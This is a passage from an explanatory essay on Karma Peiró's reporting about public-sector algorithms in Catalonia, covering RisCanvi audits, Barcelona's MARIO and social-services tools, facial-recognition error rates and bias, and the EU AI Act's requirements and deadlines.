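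The larger problem was accuracy. Dribia measured it as the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The full version scored 0.68 for violent reoffending, close to the 0.7 that Dribia cites for COMPAS.

In Dribia's data on people released in 2015, about 68 in every 1,000 returned to prison for a violent offence by 2020. At the audit's error rates, the full version would rate 19 of those 68 as high-risk, along with 93 of the 932 others. About one in six people with a high rating would commit a new violent offence, and most of the people who committed one would have had a low or medium rating. Some high-risk prisoners may have stayed out of trouble because the rating brought them closer supervision, so the tool's actual performance could be somewhat better than these estimates.

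Dribia recommended a newer machine-learning model that could also show how much each factor contributed to an individual's rating. It estimated that the share of reoffenders identified would be 10 to 20 percentage points higher with this model, at the same rate of false alarms. It also asked the administration to publish the code and to report on accuracy and bias at least every six months.

Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, also from 2024, is much harsher. Eticas interviewed prisoners and staff and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors. It concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair, that staff changed fewer than 5% of its results, and that prisoners lacked the knowledge and legal support to challenge them. The interviews provided accounts from prisoners and staff that Dribia's data could not, but Dribia is the better source on error rates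 because it had the assessments and the code.

The justice department did not answer questions from Euronews (2024) about the Eticas audit, but Andrés Pueyo did. He objected that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the algorithm had changed substantially since then. He was only partly right, because the formulas for general reoffending and for breaking a sentence were new, but those for violent reoffending, violence in prison and self-harm still used the points from 2010. By then the department had given Dribia access to its data, and it keeps the audit in its online repository.

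### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Lawyers were still debating RisCanvi in 2025 and 2026. Cueto Santa Eugenia (2025) examines it alongside VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk to victims of gender violence, and raises concerns about bias and transparency. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) discusses both systems in terms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without checking it enough. Castillo, in a research profile under his full name, Castillo Ocaranza, calls RisCanvi the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition. He considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient, which is a reason to improve it before abandoning it. The EU's AI Act classes RisCanvi as high-risk.

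Spanish law sets no single limit on how far an administration may automate its decisions. *Spain* (2026), a survey of the country's administrative law, contrasts Galicia, which requires its public sector to promote automated acts, with Aragon, which prohibits them where a decision calls for subjective criteria. Even a rule like Aragon's might not apply to RisCanvi, because the rule restricts automated acts and a Catalan official signs every decision.

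## From 2021: facial recognition, city services and new rules

In 2022 Peiró turned from prisons and benefits to how cities are run day to day. *Smart, sustainable and ethical cities*, which she wrote alone for Barcelona Metròpolis, opens with a scene set in Barcelona in 2040. Drone taxis wait above Montjuïc for people leaving a concert, and a "central brain" at the city council analyses data from cars, cameras and street furniture. Accidents have fallen, ambulances arrive sooner, and people check that the system is working. Peiró based the scene on existing pilot projects and expected it to become reality soon.

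### Barcelona's algorithms in the council's own magazine

In 2011 Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, presented Catalonia's "first smart street", with parking sensors and a motion-activated street light. A decade later, Peiró writes, smart cities were still in their infancy, largely because of a poor data culture. Few people, especially in government, knew how to use data or control the technology that depends on it, and the pandemic had exposed the disorder in every country's records. This is a more practical worry than the black boxes of her 2020 chapter, but a council that cannot put its own records in order will also struggle to check a program for bias.

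Her other condition is trust. If automated systems cause serious mistakes, people may lose faith in their institutions, their governments and the companies that serve them. She therefore asks for policies that guarantee the quality, privacy and security of data, and for citizens to take part from the conception of a system. Her claim that early involvement always does more good than consultation on a finished product is too strong, and the article gives no example of a system that residents helped to design. Still, residents who join at the start can ask whether the council needs the program at all, which is hard to ask once the council has paid for it.

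Peiró also writes that we can do nothing but trust in the technology's potential. This is as hard to reconcile with her demand for audits as the similar optimism in her 2020 chapter.

Her main local case is MARIO, a program that reads and classifies citizens' queries. According to municipal sources, staff used to have to reassign 50% of requests, and with AI the success rate is over 85%. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of misdirected queries fell from 50% to less than 15%.

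The other case is the social-services tool from her 2020 chapter. The council receives about 50,000 first visits a year, for problems ranging from money and addiction to gender violence. More than 700 professionals handle them, roughly 70 each, and the algorithm suggests what Peiró calls the most appropriate public resources. There is reason to doubt that description, because she had earlier reported that the city had never evaluated whether its aid worked.

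The city council publishes Barcelona Metròpolis, and *Karma Peiró*, her author page there, lists her as a coordinator in the council's creativity and innovation department. The figures may well be right, but she quotes no outside researcher on either program, and she leaves out the bias audit of the social-services tool that she had reported in 2020. The council does have an approved strategy for algorithms and data, which the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's page *Ayuntamiento de Barcelona* presents as a prime example of the city's commitment to democratic values. But the strategy only states what the city intends to do, and only error rates for different groups of residents would show whether MARIO serves them equally well.

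### What a success rate of 85% can hide

Suppose that MARIO receives 1,000 queries, of which 900 come from fluent writers and 100 from people who are still learning the language.

| Invented example | Queries | Sent to the right office | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Language learners | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The council could truthfully announce 85% accuracy, although the program misdirects most of the learners' queries. If staff had previously misdirected half the queries from each group, the learners would now be worse off, with 60 misdirected queries instead of 50, even though the accuracy of the whole service had risen from 50% to 85%.

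The council could look for such a gap without collecting new personal data. It could draw a random sample of queries in each language, have staff decide where each one should have gone, and compare that with where MARIO sent it. It would also have to separate the errors by subject, since someone may lose their home if a message about an eviction is lost, whereas losing one about a street lamp causes a delay of a few days.

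### Recognising one face or searching a crowd

The 2022 article gives facial recognition only part of a sentence, but Peiró covered it at more length in the computer-vision part of her 2020 chapter. She listed its use in phones, cash machines and airports, and in schools that had begun to monitor pupils with it. At Barcelona's Mobile World Congress in 2019, visitors could open the barriers with their faces. Spain's data protection agency later fined the organiser 200,000 euros for failing to assess the risks properly before the 2021 edition. Peiró also warned in the chapter that people cannot replace a stolen face as they would a stolen password.

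Facial recognition can confirm one person's identity or find people in a crowd. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face. A police camera in a square compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people, and software that is good enough for a phone can be useless for this task.

Facial recognition software can be 99.9% accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past the camera and the software wrongly matches 0.1% of those who are not on the list, giving 50 false alarms. If ten wanted people are in the crowd and the software recognises nine, the police receive 59 alarms, of which only 15% are right.

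The number of false alarms also depends on what the 0.1% refers to. If it is the error rate for a single comparison, and the list holds 1,000 photographs, each innocent passer-by has 1,000 chances of a false match. If the errors are independent, about 63% of innocent passers-by, or more than 31,000 people, would set off an alarm.

One of the chapter's examples, a 2018 test of Amazon's Rekognition software, shows the effect. Peiró writes that the software wrongly identified 28 of the 435 members of the US Congress as criminals. The American Civil Liberties Union, which ran the test, actually included both chambers, for a total of 535 members. It compared each member with 25,000 arrest photographs, so although only about one comparison in 480,000 produced a false match, 5% of the members had one.

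Amazon objected that the testers had used too low a threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the operator sets the minimum score that counts as a match. Raising this threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed suspects, the same trade-off as in predicting reoffending.

The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona ran a trial of cameras that compared customers' faces with those of people whom courts had banned from its shops. In 2021, Spain's data protection agency fined the chain about 2.5 million euros. Mercadona had processed the faces of all its customers, including children, to find a few people.

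### Who gets the false alarms

The chapter attributes unequal error rates to the training data. A program developed in Europe may have been trained on fewer black, Asian or Hispanic faces and so recognise them less well. Peiró compares this with a hand dryer that worked only for white hands. That fault is slightly different, because a dryer's sensor is not trained on photographs and its makers would have had to change the design. Her example of Google Photos, which labelled some black people as gorillas in 2015, is a closer comparison. Google responded by removing the label, but Peiró points out that the algorithm remained biased.

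The best-known early measurements of bias in face-analysis programs date from 2018 and 2019. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A year later the US standards institute NIST tested programs that recognise individual people, which is a different task. Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white faces, but some of the most accurate showed little difference.

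Software has improved greatly since then, but the gap has not disappeared everywhere. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program British police use to search their national database. At one of the lower thresholds, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. For black women the figure was 9.9%. An overall average would have hidden these differences, as it does in the MARIO example.

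The same thing can happen in the invented square. If 40,000 of the passers-by belong to a majority with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and 10,000 to a minority with a rate of 0.3%, there are still 50 false alarms. But 30 of them fall on the minority, which makes up a fifth of the crowd. Castro Valle and Montes Jaramillo (2026) argue in *Reconocimiento facial retrospectivo (RFR) y perfilamiento racial* that searches of recorded images already lead to racial profiling because of technical and legal gaps.

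An officer who looks at both photographs can reject a false match if the officer is good at comparing faces and willing to overrule the machine. Two researchers from Peiró's earlier work, her co-author Baeza-Yates and her interviewee Carlos Castillo, have studied this problem with Marina Estévez-Almenzar. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025) examines the mistakes that people and machines make. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) examines how the difficulty of the task and the machine's accuracy affect people who receive its advice.

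The chapter is weakest on facial analysis, a technique that does not identify anyone. Peiró writes that Catalan courts used it in child custody cases to tell whether a person was lying. Meritxell Bassolas, of Barcelona's computer vision centre, told her that the system detected lies from tiny facial expressions. Asked whether it could fail, Bassolas shook her head and said that people had been using and perfecting the technique for about ten years. Peiró did not pursue the question. A frightened parent can look much like a dishonest one, and ten years of use prove little unless someone has compared the results with the truth.

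The same centre, the Centre de Visió per Computador, has since presented a project to write open guidelines for evaluating bias and build an open audit tool. The centre plans to hold workshops with affected communities and base the evaluation on their knowledge, which is close to the early involvement Peiró asked for in 2022.

### Generative AI: a 2025 interview

Peiró discussed generative AI in an interview with Júlia Gómez de Porras (2025), a journalism student at Pompeu Fabra University. The full interview is in an annex to the student's final-year thesis, *Anàlisi de la implantació d'eines d'intel·ligència artificial en la comunicació interna*, on how companies use AI to communicate with staff.

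Peiró still explained that the tools are biased because they learn from a web that people wrote and repeat its prejudices. Her new example came from a marketing class she taught, where groups of students tried different tools. One group asked for a picture of a Peruvian couple and got a folkloric cliché. She said that in such pictures the men looked more pleasant and the women more deformed.

A classroom exercise can reveal a problem but cannot establish how common it is. To measure that, someone would have to request pictures of perhaps 100 couples from each of 20 countries and ask people who had not seen the requests to rate the men and the women. Still, the example extends her subject. A woman can at least appeal if a program refuses her a benefit, but a demeaning picture of Peruvians involves no decision about any one person, so the company owes nobody in particular an explanation.

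Peiró also proposed that people should not ask a tool for anything they could not check. Under this rule, someone who knows nothing about data analysis should not use it to analyse data. This is sensible advice for a company's annual report, but as a general rule it excludes too much, because people can often check an answer they could not have produced, for instance by opening the law it cites. Expertise also offers limited protection if experts stop checking, as may have happened with the prison staff who almost always accepted RisCanvi's ratings.

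Peiró had become stricter about human supervision. In 2020 she reported without objection that a program might decide alone when thousands of people applied for jobs or social aid. In the interview with Gómez de Porras, she called it a mistake not to have a person somewhere in the chain. At the time she was investigating AI systems that had harmed people, and one of her interviewees had found it horrible that a program might grant social aid without an official involved.

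Peiró's method for introducing a new tool is to test, evaluate and communicate. A company would pick about ten employees of different ages, sexes and professions and have them use the tool in their normal work for three weeks. They would note its errors and rate it from one to five. The company would tell the staff what it had learned and then repeat the trial with a larger group for three months. She would apply this method to any algorithmic system, including those that advise doctors or select CVs.

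The method costs little and gives employees a say before the company commits to the tool, but it would miss rare faults. If ten people each use the tool 20 times, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has only an 18% chance of appearing. The trial also wouldn't reveal good candidates whom a CV filter had rejected. Peiró insisted that the employees who use the tool should evaluate it. For a CV filter or a benefits program, the people being assessed would also have to take part, as she had recognised when she wrote about cities.

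She also agreed with López de Mántaras that the problem is how people use AI, not AI itself. Her example of the Peruvian couple contradicts this. The students made an ordinary request for an innocent purpose and the tool still produced a stereotype, so the company that trained the tool is at least partly responsible.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, largely exempts facial recognition software from its strictest rules if the software only confirms that people are who they say they are. Since February 2025 the Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must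 allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must authorise it, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours.

Searches of recorded video remain legal under looser conditions. The Act also bans collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build databases. It prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but that ban does not cover courtrooms like those in Peiró's chapter. Telos quotes Algorights, the network she belongs to, demanding bans on all emotion recognition and on facial recognition in publicly accessible places, neither of which the Act imposes in full.

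The rules leave open who is responsible for a mistake when the police, a court and a software company have all handled the same person's facial data. Jiménez López, Planchadell Gargallo and Villacampa Estiarte (2026) favour placing liability for the biometric data on the police and judicial authorities. Someone the police wrongly stopped would then have an identifiable body to complain to.

The main category for public services is "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. A public body must assess how such a system could harm people's rights before first using it, and must have trained staff supervise it. This meets much of what Peiró asked for on human oversight. The Act is weaker on participation, because it encourages public bodies to consult affected groups but does not require them to. It also does not generally require the independent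 audit that she and her interviewees wanted. Outside biometrics, suppliers of high-risk systems normally assess their own products.

Barcelona's social-services tool could well count as high-risk. Even if it only prepares a social worker's decision, the exemption for preparatory work does not cover systems that profile people. MARIO probably falls outside the category, because sorting queries is not on the Act's list. The transparency group Civio criticises this gap in Telos, objecting that the public register covers only high-risk systems. Some Spanish administrations have begun to go further. Valencia has its own register, the Basque Country is starting one, and Catalonia publishes technical sheets on individual systems.

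The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right still applies when an official makes the final decision. In *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, Tahiri (2025) nevertheless considers it ineffective in public administration and wants Spain to add a specific right to an explanation to its administrative procedure law.

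Older transparency law has already achieved something similar in one case. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the source code of Bosco, the program that checks applications for the electricity subsidy. Bosco applies eligibility rules that people wrote, so it may not count as AI under the Act.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and benefits. For systems already in service, the original Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply, ten years after Peiró described Barcelona's social-services tool, unless a system's design changes significantly.
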